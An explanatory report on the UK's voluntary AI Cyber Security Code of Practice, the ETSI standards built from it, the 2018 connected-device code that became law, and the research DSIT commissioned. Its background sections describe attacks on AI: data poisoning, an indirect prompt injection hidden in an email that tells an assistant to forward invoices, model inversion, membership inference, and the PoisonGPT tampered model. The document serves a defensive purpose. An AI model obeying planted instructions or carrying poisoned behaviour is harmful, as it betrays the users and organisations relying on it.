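# The UK AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and the ETSI standard based on it

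## What the code is and the background it assumes

The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (the Code) is a voluntary set of measures for protecting AI systems against attack. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 31 January 2025, after developing it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. The Code has 13 principles, covering a system from the decision to build it through to its disposal. Each principle has numbered provisions, 72 in all, that describe what an organisation should do or have in place.

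The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which has members worldwide, turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that this version had the same 13 principles and 72 items as the Code. In December 2025, ETSI replaced it with a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps most of DSIT's wording.

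In July 2026 the Prime Minister decided to break up DSIT and share out its functions among other departments. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, moved to the Cabinet Office under its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The announcement did not mention a new owner for the Code.

### Why ordinary software security was not enough

Programmers write the rules that conventional software follows, and a security flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code that they can find and patch. A machine-learning model instead gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model reproduces patterns in data. An attacker who can alter that data can therefore change how the model behaves. DSIT justified a separate code by saying that AI differs from other software, and cited data poisoning, "model obfuscation", indirect prompt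 injection and differences in how organisations manage data.

Data poisoning means putting malicious data into a training set to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past payments, and a criminal adds several thousand fraudulent ones, all of a similar size and all marked as genuine. The trained model would then let such payments through, and a code review would find nothing wrong because the code has no errors. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier*, a legal briefing on the Code, puts poisoning among the problems that do not arise with traditional software. In provision 8.2, DSIT warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

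In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them. The attack works because language models receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. For example, a company's email assistant might open a message whose last line, in white text on a white background, contains an instruction to forward the month's invoices to an outside address. The attacker does not have to break into anything. Programmers can block a similar attack on databases by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but language models have no equally firm separation.

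Other attacks aim to reveal information about the training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive information about the data it was trained on. For example, if a face-recognition system reports how confident it is in each match, an attacker could start from a blank image and keep adjusting it to raise the score for one named employee, until something like that employee's face appears. In membership inference, the attacker tries only to establish whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, an unusually confident answer about one man's record would suggest that he was among them and therefore has HIV.

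DSIT treats these terms unevenly. The Code's introduction cites indirect prompt injection as a reason for having a code, but neither the glossary nor any provision names it. Developers have to address it through broader duties, such as checking inputs and limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems. The glossary covers membership inference only under the broader term "inference attack", and ETSI's standard has no entry for that term. Neither document defines model obfuscation. DSIT also acknowledges in provision 3.4 that, whatever controls an organisation applies, "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" than in other software.

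### What falls inside the Code and what does not

The Code covers attacks on AI systems but not attacks that people carry out using AI, such as running a phishing campaign written by a chatbot or using a model to find weaknesses in a company's network. The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, the May 2024 consultation on a draft of the Code, excluded both AI safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI" as work for other parts of government, and DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025) repeated the point. The Code also excludes bias and ethics, so a recruitment model that marks down women's applications could in principle satisfy every provision, as long as nobody had tampered with it.

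Security and safety are harder to separate. Viscount Camrose, the minister who introduced the UK government's consultation, argued that many other AI risks stem from insecure systems. The Code also has a principle on human responsibility, with provisions on oversight and explainable outputs that would fit equally well in a document about safety. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it difficult to distinguish attacks on AI systems from attacks that use them. If an attacker hijacks a company's agent through prompt injection and then uses it to break into a second company, the Code covers the hijacking but not the break-in.

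Much of the government's more recent work is separate from the Code and concerns the risks it excludes. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) says ministers will explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI-related risk, including systems that evade human oversight. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute are also working out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents.

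The Code applies in any sector and to both proprietary and open-source models, although DSIT accepts that some provisions suit open-source models less well. It explicitly mentions generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and DSIT confirmed that the scope also includes frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The main exclusion is for academics who create and test systems only for research and have no plan to deploy them. A firm that builds a system for its own staff is in scope even if it doesn't sell the system. A reseller that neither develops nor deploys the models it sells probably is not. Because the exclusion refers only to academics, it is unclear whether the Code covers a company laboratory that experiments on a model it never puts to use. ETSI kept the exclusion's wording.

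### A code, a law and a standard

DSIT's guide *Cyber security codes of practice* explains that a voluntary code recommends a baseline response to a given set of risks. DSIT publishes one when it judges that industry is not doing enough about those risks. No regulator enforces the Code, and ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Organisations must still meet their legal duties. For example, a developer that trains a model on personal data has duties under UK data protection law, and following the Code does not discharge them.

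DSIT describes its codes as possible "stepping stones" to standards or regulation, and the government's 2018 code for internet-connected consumer devices eventually led to an Act of Parliament. Some respondents to the 2024 consultation wanted mandatory security requirements for AI as well, but DSIT decided to concentrate on a global standard.

A standard is voluntary too. ETSI's *Understanding standards* adopts the World Trade Organization's definition, under which a standard is a technical specification that a recognised body has approved for repeated or continuous use and "with which compliance is not mandatory". One practical difference is that the UK government can rewrite the Code by itself but has to negotiate the wording of an ETSI standard with other members. Another is that buyers in any country can write a standard into their contracts, and legislators can refer to it in a law,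 which gives it a force it does not have on its own.

ETSI issues many kinds of document, and three of them matter for the Code.

| Type | What ETSI uses it for | Who approves it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Report (TR) | Explanatory material | The committee that drafted it | TR 104 128, the guide to applying the requirements |
| Technical Specification (TS) | Technical requirements that people need quickly | The committee that drafted it | TS 104 223, April 2025 |
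| European Standard (EN) | Requirements that national bodies then adopt as national standards | Europe's national standards organisations | EN 304 223, December 2025 |

The British Standards Institution is the UK's national organisation for this purpose, according to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. Some European Standards are also "harmonised standards", which ETSI writes at the European Commission's request to supply the technical detail that companies need to comply with an EU law. The foreword to EN 304 223 does not mention such a request, so a company cannot infer from the letters EN that following the document will satisfy any EU law.

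### "Shall" and "should"

In the Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. DSIT chose these words to match the usage of standards bodies. ETSI, for example, forbids "must" in its documents except in direct citation.

The Code is voluntary, but an organisation that says it follows the Code has to meet each applicable "shall". It has more freedom to depart from a "should". Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only recommendations. Those 23 include most of the provisions on human responsibility (four of five), testing (four of six) and monitoring (three of four).

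The difference between "shall" and "should" can matter within a single provision. Under provision 3.1, Developers (who create or adapt AI systems) and System Operators (who deploy them) "shall" analyse the threats to their systems, but according to the next sentence this work only "should" address data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. An organisation could therefore meet the requirement in 3.1 without considering data poisoning, the first risk DSIT lists as a reason for a separate code. It would still have to satisfy provision 2.2, which requires systems that withstand adversarial attacks but does not list those attacks.

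### The codes around it

DSIT designed the Code as part of what it calls a modular set of five codes. AI systems are software and need the usual protections against ordinary software weaknesses, so DSIT asks readers to treat the Code as an addendum to its code on software security. This explains some gaps in the text. For instance, Provision 7.1 requires "secure software supply chain processes" without explaining what they are.

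DSIT published the *Software Security Code of Practice* on 7 May 2025. Its 14 principles for software vendors address poor communication with customers and avoidable weaknesses in how vendors develop and maintain their products. The code is mainly for senior leaders, and its full text calls for vendors to appoint one of them as senior responsible owner.

The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, published on 8 April 2025, is for boards and directors rather than the people who run security day to day. Under the code, directors should decide how much cyber risk their organisation will accept, make sure it rehearses its incident plan at least once a year, and require formal reports at least quarterly. DSIT treats it as the foundation of the whole set of codes.

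Both documents were published after the AI Code, so for its first three months the Code was an addendum to a document that DSIT had published only in draft.

The remaining two codes cover consumer devices, and apps and app stores. Which codes an organisation should follow depends on what it makes and uses. Under DSIT's approach, a retailer that buys a chatbot for its website should follow the governance code and the parts of the AI code that concern System Operators. It should also be certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme built on five basic technical controls. The company that developed the chatbot should also follow the governance code and hold a Cyber Essentials certificate, and it should follow the software code and the AI code's provisions for Developers. If it sells the chatbot as a phone app, the apps code applies as well. A few respondents to the 2024 consultation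 said they found the number of codes confusing, and DSIT replied that it was working with other officials on a consistent message for industry.

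## The consumer device code of 2018 and how it became law

The UK's 2018 device code covers consumer products that connect to the internet (the Internet of Things, or IoT), such as baby monitors, smart speakers and door locks. Like the AI Code, it became a European Standard, but the government then wrote part of it into law. There are eight years of figures on how device makers responded.

### From thirteen guidelines to a European Standard

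In October 2016 attackers used malware called Mirai to take over large numbers of poorly secured devices and flood websites with traffic. Many of the devices still had their factory-set usernames and passwords. That December the government began a review with the NCSC. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), then responsible for this policy, published a draft code in March 2018 and the final version on 14 October. David Rogers of the security company Copper Horse wrote the draft with DCMS, according to his blog post *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*.

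The UK government's *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) has 13 guidelines. Under the first three, makers should stop using default passwords, publish a contact point for people who find security flaws, and keep software updated. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) put these first because it expected them to bring the largest security benefits in the short term. The other ten cover areas such as encryption, secure storage of passwords and keys, recovery from power cuts, and deletion of personal data. Most describe a result and leave the method to the company.

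In February 2019, four months after the code came out, ETSI released TS 103 645, a technical specification that turned the guidelines into requirements for device makers in any country. It included the ban on universal default passwords and the duty to have a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells security researchers how to report a flaw. ETSI intended it as a basis for future certification schemes.

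The European Standard, EN 303 645, followed in June 2020, after national standards organisations had commented and voted on the text (Total Telecom). The standard kept the code's 13 headings and added five provisions on data protection (ETSI, 2020). The device code took 20 months to become a European Standard, compared with less than a year for the AI Code.

### Why the government legislated

DCMS opened a consultation on compulsory rules in May 2019, less than seven months after publishing the voluntary code. In DCMS's *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (2020), the minister, Matt Warman, wrote that decisive action was necessary. His main evidence was a 2018 review of 331 manufacturers supplying the UK, over 90% of which had no adequate vulnerability disclosure programme. The review showed how far manufacturers had to go, but it dated from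 the year the code came out, so it could not show that the code had failed.

In July 2020 the government still saw "significant shortcomings with products on the market", as quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, which itself called adoption of the code slow. The *Government response to the call for views on consumer connected product cyber security legislation* (2021) criticised parts of the industry for still using universal default passwords and announced that ministers would legislate.

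There was also reason to doubt that the market would fix the problem given more time. Buyers could not easily tell a secure device from an insecure one. In a survey of 6,482 consumers that DCMS cited, 72% of those who did not rank security among their top four considerations said they expected it to be built in already. Manufacturers could therefore expect little reward for spending money on security. When attackers use hijacked cameras to bring down a website, the victim is usually someone other than the cameras' buyers. The UK government's *Policy background* to the eventual Act put losses from such attacks at over £1 billion a year.

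An existing standard made it easier to legislate. In 2021 the UK government argued that internationally accepted standards were now in place and that it was time to enforce them. Manufacturers would not have to redesign products around rules specific to Britain.

DCMS at first preferred a compulsory security label, with retailers barred from selling unlabelled products. Some respondents objected that a printed label could not keep up with newly discovered flaws, and others that a label showing poor security would put retailers off. By October 2021 the preferred option in the UK government's impact assessment (2021) was to legislate for a minimum baseline drawn from the first three of the code's 13 guidelines. Several respondents to the 2019 consultation had wanted the law to cover more of them, and one feared a "race to the bottom" in which companies would do only what the law demanded. DCMS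 replied that it would start with three and add others later, but it has not yet added any.

### The three requirements

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act received Royal Assent on 6 December 2022, according to DCMS's explanatory notes (2022). The Act lets ministers set security requirements through regulations, and they did so in the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), which came into force on 29 April 2024.

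| Subject | 2018 code | Law since April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Unique to each device, with no reset to a universal default | Unique to each device or chosen by the user, and not easy to guess |
| Reports of flaws | Publish a contact point and act on reports in good time | Publish a contact point and state when people will receive an acknowledgement and status updates |
| Updates | Supply timely updates, and publish the minimum support period and the reasons for its length | Publish the minimum support period with an end date, and do not shorten it afterwards |

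Only the password rule requires a maker to change the device itself. For example, a maker cannot number its passwords ("password1", "password2") or derive them from serial numbers without proper encryption. The other two rules are about publishing information. A company that promises security updates for three months and then stops has complied if it published the end date. The regulations also set no deadline for fixing a reported flaw.

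Each product needs a statement of compliance, in which the manufacturer declares that, in its opinion, it has met the requirements. No outside laboratory has to confirm this. Manufacturers can also comply by following the matching provisions of EN 303 645. The regulations cover smartphones but exempt several kinds of product, including laptops, medical devices and smart meters.

ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* gives the maximum penalty as £10 million or 4% of the company's revenue. In the UK government's *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, the regulator promises a "pragmatic and proportionate" approach to companies that break the rules. Manufacturers and industry representatives interviewed for the UK government's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* found the requirements generally straightforward, apart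 from the one on update periods.

### What the surveys show

Copper Horse, the company of the man who drafted the 2018 code, has checked every year since then whether device makers give researchers a way to report vulnerabilities. It finds the makers through the best-seller lists of popular retailers around the world and looks online for a reporting route. The eighth survey, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026), covered 491 makers, up from 332 in the first, and 199 of the 491 had a reporting route.

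| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws | Events that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | DCMS publishes the code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | ETSI releases TS 103 645 |
| 2020 | 18.9% | ETSI releases EN 303 645 |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Government decides to legislate |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passes the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Copper Horse greatly expands its sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | The law comes into force |
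| 2025 | 40.5% | The law completes its first year in April |

The largest rise, of nearly 12 percentage points, came in the year the law took effect. It can't all be credited to the law, because the 2023 figure was low as a result of Copper Horse enlarging the sample. Measured from 2022 instead, the share rose by an average of 4.5 points a year to 2025, close to the 4.4 points a year between 2018 and 2022. Panesar and colleagues describe a continuing trend that has not accelerated.

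The law may still have had an effect. Makers had known since 2021 that it was coming, and some of the earlier growth may have been preparation for it. Changes in the sample also hide some of the improvement. Copper Horse added 68 makers in 2025, of which only 16 had a reporting route. Without those 68, the figure would have been about 43%.

The policies themselves suggest more directly that the law led at least some makers to adopt them. Some of the newer ones mention the Act or appear in the legal compliance section of a company's website, and the researchers think that Devialet, which makes speakers, and Weber, which makes barbecues, adopted theirs because of such legislation. Copper Horse also applies a stricter test, modelled on the UK law, that requires a maker to say when it will respond to a report. The share of makers that passed more than doubled in 2024, and in 2025 it reached 27.7%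 (136 makers, 39 more than the year before).

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Copper Horse separately examines the makers of the most popular connected products in large shops. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a reporting route rose from 73% to 86% at UK retailers, from 61% to 77% at those in continental Europe, and from 45% to 78% in the United States, which had no equivalent federal law. The American increase was the largest, but Copper Horse counted at most 15 makers per shop in 2025, after including 29 at Walmart in 2024, and this probably removed many obscure brands from the American figures. A policy that a company writes for the British market also counts when its products are sold in American shops.

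Manufacturers clearly adopt disclosure policies for reasons other than legal compulsion. The consumer law does not cover connected equipment for businesses, yet 44 of 48 makers of such equipment had a disclosure policy. This may be because corporate buyers ask for one.

The headline figure of 40.5% is not a compliance rate, because the sample includes makers that may not sell in the UK. The shop figures come closer. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all 15 makers that Copper Horse checked had a policy, while at Amazon UK only nine of 15 did. A policy may still be of little use. Peloton, the exercise bike company, answered only 11% of reports within the times recommended by the platform that handles them, and Tefal's product manuals printed a link that no longer worked. The surveys do not test whether the devices are secure. Copper Horse has an obvious stake in the subject, but it publishes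 its data for others to check.

### Labels, tests and recognition abroad

Other governments began using the device standard before it was finished. Finland launched a cybersecurity label in November 2019. NCSC-FI's *Finland becomes first European country to certify safe smart devices* explains that the requirements came from a draft of EN 303 645 and that the agency tested products before awarding the label. Singapore built its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme on the same standard. Signify, which makes Philips Hue lights, has labels from both countries, according to NCSC-FI. By 2021, commercial test houses such as TÜV Süd and DEKRA were offering evaluations against the standard, according to a presentation by ETSI (2021).

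These schemes needed a common way of testing, because EN 303 645 describes outcomes and two laboratories could reasonably disagree about whether a device achieves them. ETSI produced a test specification, TS 103 701, in August 2021. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI's consumer IoT cybersecurity 'conformance assessments'* describes the procedure. The supplier first fills in two documents, one stating which provisions the device meets and another giving the design details that a tester needs. A laboratory then checks the device against the standard, and it may accept existing certificates as part of the evidence. An independent body, a customer or a department of the supplier itself can act as the laboratory. ETSI does not set out how competent or independent the laboratory has to be, so two products that passed the same tests may have been scrutinised to quite different degrees.

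Germany opened its IT Security Label to applications in December 2021, starting with broadband routers and email services. The Future of Privacy Forum expected testing under TS 103 701 to be one route to the label. Australia went further by making rules compulsory for most smart devices manufactured from 4 March 2026. Panesar and colleagues note that Australia's rule on reporting security issues matches the UK's.

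A common standard also made it easier for governments to accept one another's checks. The UK signed memoranda with Singapore on 23 October 2025 and with Japan on 5 November, according to the parliamentary debate published by Westminster Brief. Both countries run voluntary labelling schemes based on EN 303 645, and the UK government concluded in *Mutual recognition agreement with Japan and Singapore to simplify compliance* that products carrying the labels already match or exceed the UK rules. Since 1 January 2026, a valid label from Singapore, or one at the first level of Japan's JC-STAR scheme, has satisfied all three UK requirements.

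The arrangement with Singapore is not quite symmetrical. A product that complies with UK law does not automatically get a Singaporean label, but its maker can use a simplified application for the lowest level, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore signs MoU with the United Kingdom on cooperation on mutual recognition*. This is reasonable because a British maker may be the only one to have checked its product.

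### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Newer documents are gradually displacing the device standard in the EU. ETSI acknowledged in 2021 that EN 303 645 was not suitable as a harmonised standard under the Radio Equipment Directive, the EU's law on wireless products, although it could inform one. The directive's cyber security requirements became mandatory on 1 August 2025, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Global Cybersecurity Regulation in 2025*, but they are a stopgap until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full.

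The EU adopted that Act in October 2024. It covers nearly all hardware and software with digital elements sold in the EU, far more than the UK law covers. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027, when companies without a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy will risk fines or the removal of their products from the market.

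The Commission has asked ETSI and two other European bodies for standards to support the Act. *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* (European Commission) reports that the first appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles for all kinds of product. More than 30 others are in preparation. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) lists smart home appliances, home security systems, connected toys and wearables among the categories in ETSI's drafts, and EN 303 645 already covers all four. Several of the drafts also require a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product's software. The UK regulations contain no similar requirement. A manufacturer could therefore comply with UK law and still have a lot of work to do before selling in Germany.

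More detailed rules are not always stricter. Panesar and colleagues criticise a draft CEN and CENELEC standard on handling vulnerabilities because it would let makers receive reports through an ordinary customer service address, which in their experience has been disastrous for researchers. The Cyber Resilience Act will make later surveys harder to interpret, because a maker that publishes a policy in 2027 may be responding to EU law, UK law or both.

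### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outsiders can easily check whether a device meets the UK's requirements. An inspector can buy two cameras of the same model and compare their passwords, then look on the maker's website for a contact point and an end date for updates. It is much harder to check whether an AI system can resist adversarial inputs, which attackers design to make a model misbehave. Even if a thousand malicious prompts fail, the next one may work. The result also depends on the tester's skill and patience, and it may no longer hold once the developer updates the model.

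The thirteenth guideline of the 2018 code also covers inputs. It says that makers should validate the data a device receives, and gives the example of a temperature reading beyond the limits of the sensor. A programmer can write a rule that rejects such a reading. An AI assistant that summarises emails has to accept almost any text, and nobody has a rule that reliably separates a hostile sentence from an ordinary one. Even for devices, where validation is easier, the government left this guideline out of the law. The device law is therefore a weak precedent for legislating on resistance to attack, but a better one for the parts of the AI Code under which a company should publish something, such as a vulnerability disclosure policy.

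Responsibility is also easier to assign for a device, because a manufacturer puts its name on the box and decides how the password works. Several companies may still contribute to a product such as a smart doorbell, and the 2018 code addressed service providers, app developers and retailers as well as manufacturers. Where a product has more than one manufacturer, the regulations make each of them meet every relevant requirement.

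That would be difficult with AI. Suppose one company trains a language model, a second adapts it for insurers, and an insurer connects it to customer records. An attacker then uses a hidden instruction to extract those records. The first company could have trained the model to resist such instructions better, but it had no control over what the insurer connected to it. The insurer could have restricted the model's access to the records, but it could not retrain the model. If all three were responsible for the whole system, each would have duties it could not carry out. Any AI law that followed the approach taken for devices would therefore first have to divide those duties between them.

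## The guidelines and research behind the code, 2023 to 2024

DSIT learned from the device code how a voluntary code could become a standard, but most of the AI Code's provisions came from elsewhere. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* describes the draft code as based on guidelines the NCSC had published six months earlier and informed by research DSIT had commissioned.

### The NCSC guidelines

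The NCSC issued its *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* on 27 November 2023, jointly with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the document. Much of the advice applies existing guidance on ordinary software to four stages in the life of an AI system. Information Age's *NCSC releases guidelines for secure AI development* summarises what each stage covers, and most of the topics reappear in the Code.

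| Stage in the guidelines | Main topics | Closest principles in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Understanding risks, modelling threats | 1 to 3 |
| Secure development | Supply chain, documentation, assets, technical debt | 5, 7 and 8 |
| Secure deployment | Protecting infrastructure and models, handling incidents, responsible release | 6, 9 and 10 |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Logging, monitoring, updates, sharing information | 11 and 12 |

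The NCSC wrote its guidelines mainly for companies that build AI systems on a model hosted by an organisation or reached through an external interface, although it urged managers, data scientists and others to read them too. DSIT's Code instead gives separate duties to different parties in the supply chain. The guidelines offer only "suggested behaviours", whereas many of the Code's provisions use the word "shall". After the 2024 consultation, DSIT added a fifth stage, end of life. Its single principle, on disposing of data and models, brought the number of principles from 12 to 13.

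### The risk assessment

On 15 May 2024 DSIT published *Research on the cyber security of AI* (2024), a collection of reports to accompany the consultation. The accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton UK and Manchester Metropolitan University wrote the risk assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024).

The researchers, working in two teams, reviewed government and industry reports and peer-reviewed academic papers up to 10 February 2024. Each team checked the other's choice of sources. They found 72 risk assessments related to AI and 28 publications on the government and industry bodies working on the subject, but none that covered AI-specific risks at every stage of a system's life. Their own assessment lists 32 vulnerabilities across four phases and describes how an attacker could exploit each one.

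| Phase | Vulnerabilities | Labelled as specific to AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 12 | 4 | Inadequate threat modelling, unreliable sources of data labels, weak authentication |
| Development | 8 | 3 | Inputs altered to cause errors, insecure supply chain, weak access controls |
| Deployment | 8 | 2 | Model stealing, extraction of hidden prompts, misconfigured cloud services |
| Maintenance | 4 | 2 | Declining model accuracy, late security patches, insufficient logging |

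Only 11 of the 32 vulnerabilities are labelled "AI" alone. Another six are ordinary software weaknesses, and the remaining 15 belong to both groups. This supports DSIT's decision to make the Code an addendum to its software code, since an organisation that dealt only with the AI-specific problems would leave most of the list untouched. The exact split is less reliable, because some labels don't fit the researchers' rule that a vulnerability is specific to AI if it arises only because AI is present. They classed insider threats as AI-specific, although a disgruntled employee can sabotage any software, and classed prompt extraction, in which an attacker recovers the hidden instructions given to a model, as shared, although ordinary software has no such prompt.

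The researchers also chose not to rank the vulnerabilities, because they thought any ranking would be subjective and found no literature to base one on. As a result, a security manager with money for three improvements would learn from the document what might go wrong, but not which problems are most likely or most costly.

Grant Thornton invited 17 organisations to interviews to see how businesses were coping. Seven took part: five of its clients and two outside experts. Among the clients, only a global bank used AI beyond standard tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. The bank assumed its existing data-loss prevention software would flag a serious breach, but had not tested this. None of the clients had a plan for responding to a security incident that affected an AI system. Five companies are too few to represent British industry, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of interviewees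 may have introduced bias.

### Real attacks and demonstrations

The risk assessment also contains case studies, 23 according to the summary but only 22 in the table. The two case studies below show how much they vary.

In the first, a real crime, a man in California submitted at least 180 fraudulent claims for unemployment benefit between October 2020 and December 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. His identity was checked by ID.me, an automated service that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. He made false driving licences from stolen personal details and pictures of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The system correctly matched the faces but failed by accepting forged licences. He was later sentenced to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

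The second, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration meant to show how easily a tampered model could enter the supply chain. In July 2023 researchers at Mithril Security altered an open-source language model so that it gave false information, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. Anyone could have downloaded it and passed the false information on. DSIT gives no evidence that the model harmed anybody.

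Judging by the descriptions, only five of the 22 cases were hostile acts by outsiders, and researchers or companies' own security testers carried out the other 17. One of the five, the compromise of a pre-release version of the PyTorch software in December 2022, used a method that works equally well on non-AI software. The attacker put a malicious package in a public repository under the same name as a component that PyTorch needed, and users' computers installed the wrong one.

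*Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), a separate study in the collection, found 23 reported vulnerabilities in AI systems that organisations were using, of which a similar proportion, under 30%, were real incidents. The two lists overlap, so this is only partly independent confirmation. Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University, also runs the AI security company Mindgard, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject, though his findings are not flattering to the field.

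### Do the defences work?

DSIT commissioned Queen's University Belfast to map the existing research and guidance. For *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI*, Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues searched two academic databases by keyword for work from 2013 to 2023, and used Google to find other documents. They selected 415 of about 18,000 publications for analysis: 323 academic papers, 41 documents from standards bodies, 31 industry reports and 20 government documents.

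They found that academic researchers had tested their ideas mostly in laboratories and under unrealistic assumptions. Of the papers on attacks, 60% dealt with "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design and internal numbers, and 25% assumed the attacker could easily interfere with training. Most of the research concerned image recognition, because attacks on images are simple to generate. The results do not carry over to other uses.

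White-box attacks are more realistic than this suggests, because anyone who downloads an open-source model has the knowledge such an attack requires, and a company may be running the same model in its product. Garraghan found that over 40% of published attacks on AI systems used publicly available model information or data endpoints.

The evidence on defences was weaker still. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. It performs well in experiments but offers no guarantee. Other methods offer mathematical proof that a model will resist attacks up to a certain strength, but they make it less accurate on normal inputs and can multiply training time by hundreds or more. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found no evaluation of any defence under real conditions and no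 evidence that anyone had deployed the academic solutions. They predicted that most would underperform once millions of people were using the systems.

Their selection may make the situation look somewhat worse than it was. They acknowledge that they limited the academic search to leading journals and conferences, which reward theory over practical deployment, and that companies do not necessarily publish what they do to protect their own systems.

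Garraghan found 45 recommended measures in 67 publications, ranging from cleaning training data to limiting how many queries a user can make. He also examined the remedies proposed in reports of actual vulnerabilities. Only 7% of these reports included a test of whether a method of detection or repair worked, and 40% made no recommendation. The rest relied on academic work about similar models or gave no supporting evidence.

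He also noticed that the main frameworks draw on a small number of sources and sometimes cite one another. His examples include the NCSC's work, on which DSIT based the Code. When the NCSC, the US standards institute NIST and Google all recommend the same measure, a reader may see three separate judgements when it could be one repeated. Such agreement still has some value, because experienced practitioners contributed to these documents and many of the measures have a long record in conventional security. Controlling who can access a model, for example, hardly needs a new experiment to justify it. The case is weaker for measures specific to AI, such as screening inputs for signs of an attack.

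### The survey of businesses

IFF Research, a market research company, carried out DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024). It interviewed 350 businesses by telephone between 10 January and 13 February 2024, asking to speak to the person responsible for cyber security. The businesses came from nine sectors, including manufacturing, finance, health and energy. Of the 350, 239 were using AI and 111 were planning to.

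A business counted as "using AI" if it used any AI tool at any level of the business, according to the questionnaire in DSIT's technical report, *AI cyber security survey* (2024). ChatGPT was the most common product, named by 38% of current users. Most of these businesses would therefore be no more than System Operators under the Code, and the survey provides little information about the companies that develop models.

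The best-known result is that 47% of the 239 businesses already using AI told IFF they had no security practices or processes specifically for the AI they deployed. Another 40% said they did, and 13% did not know. The 47% represents about 112 businesses and does not apply to all 350 or to British business in general. Among those still planning to use AI, half expected to have such practices, a quarter did not and a quarter were unsure.

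A business that answered "no" could still have general security measures. Across the whole sample, 72% had a formal policy on cyber security risks and 90% had at least one arrangement for governing or managing them. A firm that already controls its staff's accounts and devices may reasonably think that it needs nothing extra for a writing assistant. Answering "yes" could also be weak evidence of AI-specific security. When IFF asked businesses that had or intended to have AI-specific practices to describe them, 29% could not. The most common answer, from 27%, was "firewalls for AI", and some named ordinary measures such as passwords.

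IFF asked businesses why they had no AI-specific practices, or no plans for them. Of the roughly 140 businesses asked, 14%, or about 20, had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it. DSIT reports those two answers as one, so the number that had not considered it is smaller, but unknown. Another 14% said they did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 10% said their general security already covered it, so the survey is poor evidence of widespread neglect.

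Another finding better supports DSIT's case for acting. IFF asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build any specific security requirements or features into their products. Of these, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Customers like these give developers little reason to spend more on security, much as the government had found with connected devices.

These figures describe only the businesses that took part. IFF called 10,924 businesses to obtain its 350 interviews, a response rate of 3%, although many of the others did not qualify because they had no interest in AI. It deliberately included more large and medium-sized firms than a random sample would contain. The researchers did not weight the answers to correct for this, because doing so would have left too few interviews to analyse by size or sector.

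### How often attacks happen and what they cost

None of the studies estimates how often attackers target AI systems. That would require knowing how many systems were in use and how many were attacked, and neither number can be worked out from published cases. Victims may keep quiet about an attack or fail to notice it, as Garraghan points out, while researchers have good reason to publicise their demonstrations. The only breach rate in the collection comes from IFF's survey, in which 4% of businesses that had outsourced the development of their AI said they had suffered a breach through it. Only about 35 businesses had outsourced development, so 4% is one or two firms.

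Figures for losses are just as scarce. The case studies give a loss for only two attacks, the Californian fraud and a Chinese one in which two people deceived a tax office's facial recognition system and obtained $77 million. Both involved identity checks, and neither helps to estimate the cost of a poisoned model or a hijacked assistant. None of the studies compared organisations that followed the NCSC guidelines with those that did not, so DSIT could not say how much harm its draft would prevent.

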